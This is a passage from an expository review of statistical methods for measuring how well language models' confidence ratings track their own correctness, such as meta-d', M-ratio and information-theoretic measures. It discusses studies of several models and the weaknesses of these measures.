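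Researchers can also estimate a separate meta-d' for each answer, for instance to see whether an AI system assesses its "positive" answers better than its "negative" ones. But a difference between the two values is hard to interpret. Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer whose evidence had a wider spread for one stimulus than for the other, and found that a model with equal spreads and two values of meta-d' fitted the data well. A model with unequal spreads also fitted data simulated with equal spreads and two values of meta-d'. The ratings alone may therefore not show whether the observer's evidence or its self-assessment differs between the answers.

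### Three language models on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean estimated M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (without its reasoning mode) and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged the tone of sentences, whether sentences came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from them. The researchers presented each sentence in a new conversation and used a single prompt to ask for the answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

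The two new tasks used 10,000 sentences per model. The tone task needed 20,000 because the models made few mistakes on it. At a d' above 3, only about one answer in twenty is wrong, and the estimate depends heavily on how the model rates those wrong answers.

| Task | Model | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio (95% interval) | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 (0.82–0.89) | 0.87 |
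| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 (0.66–0.73) | 0.80 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 (0.81–0.92) | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 (0.59–0.72) | 0.63 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 (0.71–0.84) | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 (0.78–0.88) | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 (0.62–0.79) | 0.57 |
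| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 (0.58–0.81) | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios were below 1 by more than the margin that Servajean and Servajean treated as negligible. By this measure, every model's confidence ratings were informative, but less informative than they could have been given its answers.

The value of correcting for d' is clearest when d' varies. GPT-5's AUROC2 ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 across the tasks, while its M-ratio stayed between 0.83 and 0.87. Differences in d' also explain why DeepSeek on the tone task had a higher AUROC2 than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task but a lower M-ratio.

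On the missing-word task, GPT-5's d' was more than twice that of the other models. The models' M-ratios were much closer together than their AUROC2 values, which were 0.77 for GPT-5 and 0.57 and 0.55 for the others. Servajean and Servajean could not rule out that the differences in M-ratio were too small to matter. Judged by AUROC2 alone, GPT-5 would seem far better than the other models at recognising its own errors.

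A model's M-ratio on one task may not generalize to others. Mistral had the highest ratio of all on the tone task, at 0.90, but its ratios on the other two were 0.77 and 0.69. Neither GPT-5's ratio nor DeepSeek's differed significantly between tasks.

The M-ratio also leaves out the information lost when an observer uses only a few confidence ratings. Mistral's meta-d' on the speech-or-writing task was 1.77. An unbiased optimal observer with that d' would reach an AUROC2 of 0.77 if it could report any probability, but Mistral reached only 0.67, likely because it used little more than two of the five ratings outside the tone task. Meta-d' adjusts for this because the fitting procedure can place the cut-offs wherever the observer seems to have put them, but someone using the ratings to rank 10,000 answers would still be limited by how few Mistral used.

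Labelling mistakes could also lower the M-ratio. People labelled the tone of the sentences, and if one label in a hundred were wrong, nearly a fifth of the models' apparent errors on this task would be right answers. A model would often give those answers high confidence ratings, which would be scored as high confidence in errors.

In separate experiments without the ratings, Servajean and Servajean tested whether the models changed their answers to suit the risk. Some prompts warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk. An optimal observer would then demand stronger evidence before giving that answer, shifting its criterion, c. GPT-5 shifted in the right direction on every task. When it looked for a missing "the", for example, its criterion was −0.03 without a warning, −1.43 when one answer was risky and 0.77 when the other was. The other models usually did too, but by less. On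 the tone task, DeepSeek's criterion moved only from 0.14 to 0.31 between the two warnings. The experiments tested the direction of the shift but not whether its size was optimal, since the optimal size would depend on the exact penalty for each error.

### Criticisms of the M-ratio

Critics doubt that the M-ratio is as independent of other factors as Maniscalco and Lau intended. Dayan cites evidence that it still varies with type 1 performance and with the general tendency to give high or low ratings. He also points out that real ratings may not fit the assumed model, and that the measure doesn't account for how fine the rating scale is. A rater who can tell answers that are 80–85% likely to be right from those that are 85–90% likely knows more than one who groups them together, but both normally get the same meta-d'. Dayan's alternative, metacognitive information, is higher for the rater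 who makes the finer distinction.

Other evidence supports the M-ratio. Dayan analysed data from 20 people who judged striped patterns at three levels of contrast. Meta-d' rose clearly with contrast, but dividing it by d' removed most of the difference. In *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) found that meta-d' was usually stable when an observer's criteria changed, but could become unstable in extreme cases.

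Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, applied the same tests to 17 measures, using six existing datasets in which people made two-way perceptual choices and rated their confidence. Five were uncorrected measures, including meta-d' and AUROC2. Rahnev derived ten more by taking each of these five and either dividing it by the value that signal detection theory predicts for an optimal observer or subtracting that value from it. The remaining two come from models of how people produce their confidence ratings.

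To test the precision of the measures, Rahnev altered a small share of the trials, lowering the confidence rating by one step after a correct answer and raising it by one step after a wrong one. Every measure fell, as a valid measure should. A few misplaced ratings can substantially lower an observer's measured efficiency. In one dataset, altering 2% of the ratings lowered the average meta-d' from 1.14 to 0.98, and altering 6% lowered it to 0.72.

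He then compared the fall in each measure with that measure's ordinary variation between batches of trials. Averaged over all 17 measures, the effect of spoiling 2% of the ratings was 0.35 standard deviations with 50 trials per batch, 0.50 with 100, 0.70 with 200 and 1.04 with 400. Precision thus grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials. If this pattern continued to 10,000 trials, the effect would be about five standard deviations, which would be unmistakable.

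Rahnev also tested for unwanted influences on the scores by comparing easy and difficult versions of a task, and by recoding people's ratings to make them look more or less confident in general. The table gives the average effects as Cohen's d, a difference between averages divided by a standard deviation. An unaffected score would have an effect of zero.

| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of generally higher ratings |
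|---|---|---|
| Meta-d' | +2.47 | +0.44 |
| AUROC2 | +2.29 | +0.51 |
| M-ratio (meta-d' divided by d') | −0.18 | +0.27 |
| AUROC2 divided by its expected value | −0.39 | +0.09 |
| Meta-d' minus d' | −0.58 | +0.43 |
| AUROC2 minus its expected value | −0.49 | +0.10 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Meta-uncertainty | +0.06 | +0.27 |

All five uncorrected measures rose steeply when the task became easier. Division removed most of this effect but slightly overcorrected, so the M-ratio was a little lower on easy tasks. Subtraction overcorrected more. This can happen because the gap between meta-d' and d' can grow with d' even when the observer's efficiency stays the same. For example, if an observer's M-ratio is always 0.8, its meta-d' is 0.2 below d' when d' is 1 and 0.6 below when d' is 3.

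Response bias seemed to have little effect on any of the measures, but Rahnev had only one suitable dataset, with ten participants.

The M-ratio was inconsistent from day to day. With 400 trials a day, agreement between M-ratios from different days was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.84 for d'. No corrected measure exceeded 0.5. Within a single dataset, however, scores from odd and even trials agreed closely once there were at least 100 trials. Studies that look for a link between people's M-ratios and a lasting trait, such as brain structure, may therefore need very large samples.

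Rahnev nevertheless keeps the M-ratio as the default, because no other measure clearly outperformed it. Meta-noise and two other ratios did about as well, while each of the rest had at least one serious weakness. He recommends using several measures together and choosing tasks with a d' above 1, which corresponds to more than about 69% correct. Below that, dividing by d' magnifies small errors. An error of 0.1 in meta-d' changes the M-ratio by 0.05 when d' is 2, but by 0.5 when d' is 0.2.

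He also warns that an M-ratio below 1 does not necessarily mean the confidence judgement was based on less information than the answer, because a shifting standard for "high confidence" can lower the ratio even when the information is intact.

### Modelling the noise in confidence

Meta-noise measures this kind of shifting. In Shekhar and Rahnev's model, the observer answers as in standard signal detection theory, but the cut-offs for confidence vary from trial to trial, and meta-noise is the amount of variation. Suppose the cut-off for a high rating is usually 1 standard deviation from the criterion. If it is 0.8 on one trial and 1.25 on the next, evidence at a distance of 1 gets a high rating the first time and a low one the second. The cut-offs' distances from the criterion follow a lognormal distribution, which has no negative values, so a cut-off can't fall on the wrong side of the criterion.

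Meta-uncertainty, from the CASANDRE model by Boundy-Singer and colleagues, measures how much an observer's estimate of the noise in its own evidence varies from trial to trial. The observer divides the distance between the evidence and the criterion by this estimate. If the distance and the noise are both 1, the result should be 1. An observer that estimates the noise as 0.5 gets 2 and is overconfident, while one that estimates it as 2 gets 0.5 and is underconfident.

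Both models have explicit assumptions and can analyse easy and difficult questions together while accounting for the difference in difficulty. Rahnev expects such models to replace the M-ratio eventually. For now, they also complement it, because higher ratings in general tend to raise the M-ratio but lower the meta-noise score (where less noise means a higher score). A result that appears with both measures is therefore unlikely to come from a tendency towards high ratings.

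Neither measure is ready to replace the M-ratio. Meta-uncertainty was only about 56% as precise as the other measures, which may partly explain why difficulty seemed to affect it so little. Neither measure can be negative, so neither can represent an observer whose ratings draw on more information than its answers, a case in which the M-ratio exceeds 1. The two measures were also almost unrelated across people, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.15. If both measured one general ability to judge one's own answers, people who did well on one should have done well on the other.

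When Rahnev wrote, meta-noise was available only in Matlab, a commercial programming environment. The Python package from Ranjan and colleagues now computes all 17 measures and reproduces his main results. However, the Python and Matlab estimates of meta-d' and the M-ratio for the same person sometimes differed by as much as 0.14, because the two versions search for the best fit in different ways.

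### What more trials can fix

Several of these problems are less serious for AI systems than for people. Rahnev recommends at least 400 trials per person in studies of individual differences, which is demanding for volunteers. A language model can answer 10,000 questions at modest cost, as long as someone has labelled them. Researchers can also retest the same version of a model with the same settings, and tiredness will not affect the results. The low agreement between days is therefore mainly a problem for research on people, although a company may update the model behind a product without changing the name.

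More trials also help when d' is low, but they don't remove the difficulty. Mistral's d' on the missing-word task was 1.24, and even with 10,000 answers the interval for its M-ratio ran from 0.58 to 0.81. Choosing an easier task can work better than collecting more answers to a difficult one. But scores can also be unstable when a task is too easy, so Rahnev excluded people who were right more than 95% of the time. The models came close to that level when they judged tone.

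He also left out anyone who gave the same rating on more than 85% of trials. Language models may often fail this test. The Qwen2.5 models described earlier gave a confidence of 90 or higher in nearly nine out of ten replies, so grouping their ratings into a few levels would put almost all of them in the top level. Asking more questions would yield more of the rare low ratings, but most answers would still have the same rating.

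More trials cannot correct a false assumption. If the evidence doesn't follow two normal distributions with equal spread, 20,000 answers will give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The same is true if the questions differ in difficulty or the rating scale distorts the result (both discussed in a later section). Open-ended questions do not fit the two-way model at all. A large sample does, however, make a poor fit easier to detect. System A's 32 errors were too few to show whether the small differences between its ratings and the model's predictions were real. With a thousand errors, a researcher can compare the observed and predicted share of answers at every rating, and has good reason to distrust the M-ratio if they don't match.

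## Answers that are not two-way choices

Most questions people ask an AI system don't have exactly two possible answers. A system asked which river runs through Vienna could name any river, or something that isn't a river. A researcher can mark the reply right or wrong, so AUROC2, calibration error and the Brier score still work. But the question has no S1 or S2 and no cut-off between them, so there are no hit and false-alarm rates from which to calculate d'. Without d', researchers can't use the standard model to calculate how informative an optimal observer's confidence would be.

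In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues say that extending these efficiency measures to open-ended answers is unexplored. Researchers can change the questions, compute the posterior for each option when there are several, or use a measure that doesn't need d'.

### Treating correctness as the stimulus

One shortcut is to treat "right answer" and "wrong answer" as the two stimuli. The original version of Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* did this with factual questions, sorting answers into eight ranges by their average token log-probability. In effect, the upper four ranges count as the response "right" and the lower four as "wrong", and the position within each half serves as the confidence rating. The resulting d' measures how well a single cut through the confidence scale separates right answers from wrong ones, and meta-d' measures how well the finer ranges do it. Both come from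 the same table of confidence and correctness.

Two invented systems, C and D, illustrate the consequence. In both, confidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, for right and wrong answers alike. Average confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, by 1.5 in System C and by 0.5 in System D. Each system's cut is midway between its two averages.

| | Right answers above the cut | Wrong answers above the cut | "d'" | "Meta-d'" | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
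|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.86 |
| System D | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.64 |

System C's confidence is far more useful, but both systems have an M-ratio of 1. The ratio would still be 1 if confidence were almost worthless.

It moves away from 1 when right and wrong answers differ in spread. If both distributions are normal, the hit and false-alarm rates at every possible cut satisfy

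z(H) = a + s z(F)

where a is a constant and s is the spread for wrong answers divided by the spread for right ones. The difference z(H) − z(F) is then a + (s − 1)z(F). When s is 1, this is the same at every cut. Otherwise it depends on the cut, so the one used for d' disagrees with those used for meta-d'. When Cacioli later compared the M-ratios of four language models with their values of s, the two orderings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The ratios had measured the shape of the confidence distributions.

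*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) rejects meta-d' for open-ended questions and instead uses a type 2 d' based on the model's yes-or-no replies when asked whether its answers are correct. This works for any kind of question, but the score depends on how readily the model says "yes", a weakness that Fleming and Lau warned about. In the two-way model, an optimal observer with d' = 2 has a type 2 d' of 0.97 if it says "yes" to 88% of its answers and 1.42 if it says "yes" to 31%, even though its evidence and its use of that evidence are the same in both cases. Training that only made a model more reluctant to say "yes" could therefore look like an improvement in self-knowledge.

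### Turning multiple-choice questions into pairs

Multiple-choice questions can be made to fit the standard model. In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) pair the correct option with each wrong one and present every pair in both orders, so a four-option question becomes six two-way questions. The AI system answers each question and gives a confidence level, which the researchers sort into a few ratings.

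They use the answers and ratings to estimate counterparts of meta-d' and the M-ratio. Their fit minimises the squared difference between the observed and predicted shares of each rating, while requiring accuracy to rise from each rating to the next.

The study tested three models, now old, on eight sets of questions covering mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles, medicine and business ethics. These are the average ratios for three ways of obtaining confidence.

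| Confidence signal | LLaMA2-70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated when asked | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Stated after proposing several candidate answers | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

GPT-4 did best with every signal, but the choice of signal mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-3.5 scored far higher with agreement among its answers as the signal than GPT-4 did with stated confidence. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores of stated confidence to overconfidence, but overconfidence alone shouldn't lower the ratio, because the fit can place the cut-offs anywhere. The stated figures must also have separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

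Wang and colleagues' main evidence that the ratio is independent of task difficulty is its stability. For GPT-3.5's stated confidence, the ratios for all eight sets lie between 0.319 and 0.328, which is closer agreement than sampling error should allow. Two of the sets, Global Facts and Business Ethics, have only 100 questions each, or 600 after conversion. In the experiments by Servajean and Servajean, even 10,000 answers from a model at moderate difficulty gave an interval at least about 0.1 wide, and 600 answers should give one about four times as wide. For comparison, Wang and colleagues report that AUROC2 has a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 0.73 across the sets, but values between 0.5 and 1 cannot have a coefficient above about half that. Either many of the AUROC2 values were below chance or the calculation was wrong.

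They also found that combinations of model and signal with higher ratios did better on a task that rewards declining to answer when unsure. But GPT-4 is generally the stronger model, so we would expect it to do better at both.

Conversion also changes what the researcher measures. Suppose a model rates one wrong option as more plausible than the right answer, and the other two as less plausible. It gets the original question wrong but gets four of the six converted versions right. Its confidence in those four answers is weak evidence of whether it would have detected its original mistake. The method can show how well a model assesses its choices between two options, which may differ from how well it assesses an answer it picked from four options or composed itself.

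### Confidence with three or more options

Keeping all the options avoids this problem, provided that the posterior probability of each can be calculated. The optimal confidence is still the posterior probability of the chosen option, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided among the others. Other rules that give the same confidence as this one for two options can give a different confidence for three.

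| Posterior probabilities of the three options | Optimal confidence | Gap between the top two |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 38%, 2% | 60% | 22 points |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50% | 25 points |

An observer who judged by the gap would be more confident in the second case, although the answer is less likely to be right.

People seem to do something like this. In *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, Li and Ma (2020) showed participants three clouds of coloured dots and one black dot. Participants decided which cloud the black dot belonged to and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. The clouds stayed on the screen throughout, so participants could see the information needed to compute the posterior.

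In one arrangement, the clouds had a standard deviation of 2 degrees of visual angle and were centred at −3, −2 and 3 on the horizontal axis. If the black dot is at −2.5, midway between the two close clouds, each of them has a posterior probability of 49% and the third has 1%. At 0.5, midway between the second and third clouds, the probabilities are 19%, 40% and 40%, so an optimal observer would be least confident there. Participants, however, were least confident around the two close clouds, where they had almost ruled out one option but could hardly choose between the other two.

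Li and Ma fitted three models, which based confidence on the posterior probability of the chosen option, the gap between the posterior probabilities of the top two options, or the uncertainty of the whole posterior distribution. They compared the models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures fit with a penalty for the number of parameters. The gap model beat the chosen-option model by 391 points across the 13 participants in the first experiment and by 541 across the 11 in the second. In a third experiment, participants learned the right answer after every trial, and the gap model's advantage fell to 100 points. A simulation suggested that the advantage fell because more of the dots lay far to one side, where the models' predictions agree.

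Li and Ma suggest that people report how sure they are of having made the best available choice. Someone whose estimates of the probabilities are noisy may not have picked the most probable answer, and this mistake is more likely when the top two answers are close in probability. Such a report could be sensible for a person deciding whether to think longer, but it is not optimal as a report of the probability of being right.

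Later experiments mostly support the view that confidence depends on the gap in evidence between the top two options. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *A novel behavioral paradigm reveals the nature of confidence computation*, asked people which of three colours was most common in a cloud of dots. Changing the counts from 98, 84 and 48 to 98, 72 and 72 made people more accurate but less confident. A model based on the evidence gap fitted better than the posterior model for 17 of 25 people in one experiment and 11 of 15 in another, so a sizeable minority may follow a different rule.

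In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025) had 60 people identify handwritten digits from 1 to 8, and modelled their evidence with a neural network. Of the seven rules tested, the gap in raw evidence again fitted best and the posterior of the chosen digit fitted worst. One of the better rules was the posterior of the chosen digit minus the average posterior of the rest, which fitted better than the posterior alone by about 69 AIC points per person. But as Li and Ma point out, if the probabilities add up to 1, this rule is only a rescaled version of the posterior, so the two should fit equally well. The difference probably comes from how the probabilities were computed, which makes the poor result for the posterior rule less convincing.

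Shekhar and colleagues also object that no option in Li and Ma's task was objectively correct. That is true of the first two experiments, in which the dot's position did not come from any of the clouds. In the third experiment, the position came from one of the clouds, and the gap model still fit the data best.

Researchers can accidentally depart from the optimum in the same way when they measure a language model's confidence. The answer-logit difference gives the same ordering as the posterior when there are two options, but with four, the difference between the top two scores ignores the other two and may rank answers differently from the model's own probabilities.

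### Metacognitive information

For open-ended answers there may be no list of options at all. Metacognitive information, or meta-I, which Dayan proposed, needs only the confidence reports and a record of which answers were right. It is the mutual information between confidence and correctness, the average amount by which a confidence report reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. If a share a of answers is correct, the uncertainty in bits is the entropy

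h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

which is 1 when a is 50% and 0 when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Group the answers by stated confidence, with n_j answers and accuracy a_j in group j. Then

meta-I = h(a) − Σ (n_j / n) h(a_j)

System A, which was right 84% of the time, starts with an uncertainty of 0.634 bits.

| Stated confidence | Share of answers | Share correct | Remaining uncertainty (bits) |
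|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 44% | 95% | 0.27 |
| 90% | 33.5% | 84% | 0.64 |
| 80% | 22.5% | 62% | 0.96 |

The remaining uncertainty averages 0.548 bits, so meta-I is 0.086 bits. The average logarithmic score would improve by the same 0.086 bits if someone reported the actual accuracy at each of System A's confidence levels instead of reporting 84% for every answer.

Meta-I doesn't depend on the names of the confidence levels, so it doesn't measure calibration. A system that said "99%" only when it was wrong and "80%" only when it was right would have the highest possible meta-I. Meta-I also rises with finer distinctions in confidence. In Dayan's data on striped patterns, it kept rising, on average, up to ten levels.

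Small samples inflate this measure. If someone shuffled System A's reports among its 200 answers, destroying any real relationship, the formula would still give about 0.007 bits on average. Researchers estimate this excess by shuffling the reports many times, then subtract it from the original value.

### Choosing the maximum

Whether 0.086 bits is good depends on what was attainable. Dayan gives two ways to scale meta-I. One divides it by the meta-I of an optimal observer with the same d', in the standard model with normal distributions. A score of 1 then means roughly what an M-ratio of 1 means. At d' = 2 this observer attains 0.117 bits, so System A scores about 0.73. Part of System A's shortfall comes from having only three levels, since the optimal observer would attain 0.102 bits if it used three levels in the same proportions.

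The other measure divides meta-I by the entropy of correctness, h(a). It doesn't require d', so it works for any kind of answer. But a system scores 1 only if its confidence identifies every error, as the perfect-ordering oracle's does. On this scale, System A scores 0.14 and the optimal observer scores only 0.19.

Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, propose a third scale, which takes accuracy as given and asks how much information confidence could carry at best. For two equally likely options, the maximum is

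h(a) − 2(1 − a)

An observer reaches it if every answer is either a blind guess or completely certain. At 84% accuracy, 32% of the answers would be guesses and 68% would be certain. The table shows how an optimal observer in the standard model would score on each scale.

| d' | Accuracy | Entropy (bits) | Optimal observer's meta-I (bits) | Divided by its own value | Divided by entropy | Divided by the maximum for that accuracy |
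|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.89 | 0.052 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.63 | 0.117 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.35 | 0.114 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

A score of 0.2 on the entropy scale can therefore mean very different things for a strong AI system and a weak one. It is slightly above the maximum under the standard model at d' = 2, more than three times the maximum at d' = 1, and about 60% of the maximum at d' = 3, so it is not simply a fifth of optimal.

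Meyen and colleagues call the entropy scale "overly penalizing" for two-way choices. A sensible observer who was certain of an error would switch to the other answer, so the score can't exceed about 0.50 when accuracy is 84%. This limit doesn't apply to open-ended questions, where a score of 1 is possible in principle.

An observer can also score well on one scale and poorly on another. In an invented example from Meyen and colleagues, a participant gets 70% of 400 two-way answers right and has a meta-I of 0.14 bits. This is 2.5 times what the standard model allows, but only 16% of the entropy and about half the maximum for that accuracy. The M-ratio is 1.8. The participant seems to know some answers and guess the others, which normal distributions don't describe well. People's confidence on general-knowledge questions sometimes follows this pattern, so the standard optimal observer may be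 the wrong benchmark for factual questions, even those with just two options.

The standard model is also a poor benchmark for a system that learns more after it answers. Dayan simulated an observer with a d' of 1 that received much better evidence before rating its confidence. Its meta-I was 0.62 bits, 12 times what the standard model allows. Dividing meta-I by the entropy gave 0.7, which is more useful because it shows that about 30% of the uncertainty remained.

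For questions with more than two options, Meyen and colleagues calculate the minimum and maximum information that an answer and a full set of probabilities can give about the right option. For four equally likely options and 40% accuracy, these are 0.08 and 0.65 bits. An observer reaches the maximum by always ruling out one or two options with certainty and treating the rest as equally likely. This calculation needs a probability for every option, which an open-ended answer doesn't provide.

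### Four small models and three versions of one study

Cacioli's study shows how much these choices can matter. Four small open models each answered 8,000 factual questions, 5,000 from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. The study counted an answer as right if it matched, or nearly matched, an entry in a list of accepted answers.

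The original version reported M-ratios, using correctness in place of the stimulus. By that measure, Mistral-7B was the least efficient model. A version dated 15 July 2026 withdrew the M-ratios for the reasons given above and replaced them with meta-I divided by the entropy of correctness. By the new measure, Mistral-7B was the most efficient. The table gives the results at a temperature of 1, before a further correction.

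| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | M-ratio, TriviaQA (original version) | Meta-I / entropy, TriviaQA (15 July) | Meta-I / entropy, Natural Questions (15 July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 43% | 0.85 | 0.328 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 43% | 1.05 | 0.292 | 0.140 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54% | 0.98 | 0.276 | 0.192 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60% | 1.05 | 0.143 | 0.108 |

The original version already showed a sign of a problem. Mistral's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than Gemma-2's did, but Mistral's M-ratio was lower. Mistral was right on 10% of the quarter of answers in which it was least confident and 88% of the quarter in which it was most confident. For Gemma-2, the figures were 31% and 86%.

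That version also argued that the M-ratio was the better guide for choosing a model. In the half of each model's answers with the highest confidence, Gemma-2 was right 77.4% of the time and Mistral 70.7%. But Gemma-2 was far more accurate to begin with, and selecting answers by confidence raised its accuracy by 17 points, compared with 28 for Mistral.

In the 15 July version, ranking the models by information on TriviaQA exactly reversed their ranking by accuracy. Cacioli treated this result cautiously. A weak model makes many obvious errors, which are easy to detect from its confidence, while a stronger model's errors are mostly near misses. The entropy scale doesn't correct for this difference, and the scale that might needs a d'. The pattern was also fragile. With four models, a perfect reversal has a 1 in 24 chance of arising at random, and this one depended on a 0.1 percentage point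 difference in accuracy between Mistral and Llama-3-Base. On Natural Questions, the two Llama models changed places.

A third version, dated 30 July, corrected errors in scoring the answers, and Mistral fell from first to third of the four models on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, its score dropped from 0.243 to 0.085, while Gemma-2's remained 0.108. The text still describes Gemma-2's confidence as the least informative on both datasets, although Mistral's score is now lower on Natural Questions.

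Faulty scoring can make confidence look more informative than it is. For example, if a scorer marks correct but wordy answers as wrong, and those answers tend to have low token probabilities, low confidence will appear to predict errors that the model never made. A large sample or a better formula can't prevent this. The 15 July version's 95% interval for Mistral on TriviaQA was narrow, from 0.307 to 0.353, because it covered only sampling error.

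After the correction, Gemma-2 still ranked last on TriviaQA, and the argument against the M-ratio still held because it is based on how the ratio is constructed. But Mistral no longer ranked first, so the claim that the least accurate model had the most informative confidence was no longer correct as originally stated.

Liu and colleagues cite the study as early evidence that a model's metacognitive efficiency depends on the subject. The 15 July version described this finding as unchanged by the switch of measures. It did still find differences between subjects, but they were not the same differences. Gemma-2's M-ratio for geography had been 1.51, the highest for any model in any subject, whereas its information score was 0.065, the lowest of all.

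## Does a model's confidence behave like an optimal observer's?

The measures described so far score how informative confidence is. Researchers can also test whether confidence rises and falls in the same pattern as an optimal observer's. This requires a task in which they control how strongly the evidence favours each answer, but they don't have to compute the correct confidence on every trial.

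The neuroscientists Adam Kepecs, Balázs Hangya, Joshua Sanders and their colleagues developed this approach, called statistical decision confidence, for animals and people. In one version, a rat smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right depending on which is stronger. It then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts a new trial. The rat can't report its confidence, but its willingness to wait is a sign of it.

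### Four signatures

Each stimulus has a strength, Δ, which is positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. The observer has only a noisy version of it,

x = Δ + ε

where ε is random noise that averages zero. As in the two-way model described earlier, the sign of x determines the answer, and the optimal observer's confidence rises with |x|. Four signatures follow from this model.

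1. Choices follow the evidence. As Δ increases, the observer more often gives the answer that positive values favour.
2. Signed confidence follows the evidence. If confidence in one answer counts as positive and confidence in the other as negative, its average rises with Δ.
3. Confidence predicts correctness at fixed difficulty. Among stimuli of equal strength, the more confident answers are more often right.
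4. As the stimulus gets stronger, confidence rises on correct trials but falls on errors.

The fall in confidence on errors is the least obvious of these. An error happens when noise pushes x across zero to the wrong side. With a weak stimulus, this takes little noise, and x can easily land well past zero. With a strong stimulus, noise large enough to push x past zero is rare, and noise large enough to push it much farther is rarer still. So x usually lands just past zero, where confidence is low. On correct trials, a stronger stimulus moves x farther into the right side. Here are the averages when the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

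| Stimulus strength | Accuracy | Average \|x\| when right | Average \|x\| when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

On a graph, the lines for right and wrong answers start together and move apart, a pattern called the folded X. Many simple rules don't produce this pattern. For example, a system whose confidence reflected only how different two images looked would be more confident on easy stimuli whether it was right or wrong.

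### Judging contrast, size and shape

In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Kumaran and colleagues looked for these signatures in the answer-logit difference, using its size as the model's confidence. They tested three models that answer directly (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B) and one reasoning model, Gemini Flash 3. A reasoning model's scores become extreme once it has written its answer, so they cut Gemini's reasoning off at 90% of its length and then asked for an answer.

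The models judged which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape between a square and a circle was more angular or more round. Gemini did only the contrast task.

Variation across images replaced the noise ε. Every contrast patch had a new random pattern. The circles varied in position by up to 6 pixels in each direction, and the shapes varied in position and differed in size by up to 6%.

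Kumaran and colleagues left out Gemma 4's size judgements, which were right only 51% of the time. In all nine other combinations of model and task, the answer-logit difference predicted correctness at fixed difficulty. The folded X appeared in every combination except Gemma 3 on the contrast task, where confidence in wrong answers stayed flat as the stimulus got stronger. For Qwen on the same task, the difference grew by 8.1 per unit of stimulus strength when the model was right and shrank by 1.1 when it was wrong.

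The table shows how well stimulus strength and the answer-logit difference separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

| Model | Task | Stimulus strength | Answer-logit difference | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Contrast | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Contrast | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| | Size | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| | Shape | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
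| Gemma 4 12B | Contrast | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| | Shape | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Gemma 4's shape judgements stand out for their drop from 0.91 to 0.82. If stimulus strengths follow a normal distribution centred on zero, |x| and |Δ| predict an unbiased observer's errors equally well. The strengths in this experiment were distributed differently, but the drop still suggests that the answer-logit difference was a poor guide to the evidence in that task.

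### City populations and blurred scenes

The same signatures appeared when the evidence came from memory. In 50,000 comparisons of city populations, Qwen was right 61.8% of the time. The population ratio only weakly predicted its choices, since what a model remembers about a city depends on more than the city's size. But the answer-logit difference rose with the ratio when Qwen was right and fell when it was wrong. Gemma 3 showed the same pattern more clearly.

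The answer-logit difference had an AUROC2 of only 0.59 for both models. For the standard model, an optimal observer that was right 61.8% of the time would reach just 0.60, so better use of the evidence behind the answers could hardly have raised the score.

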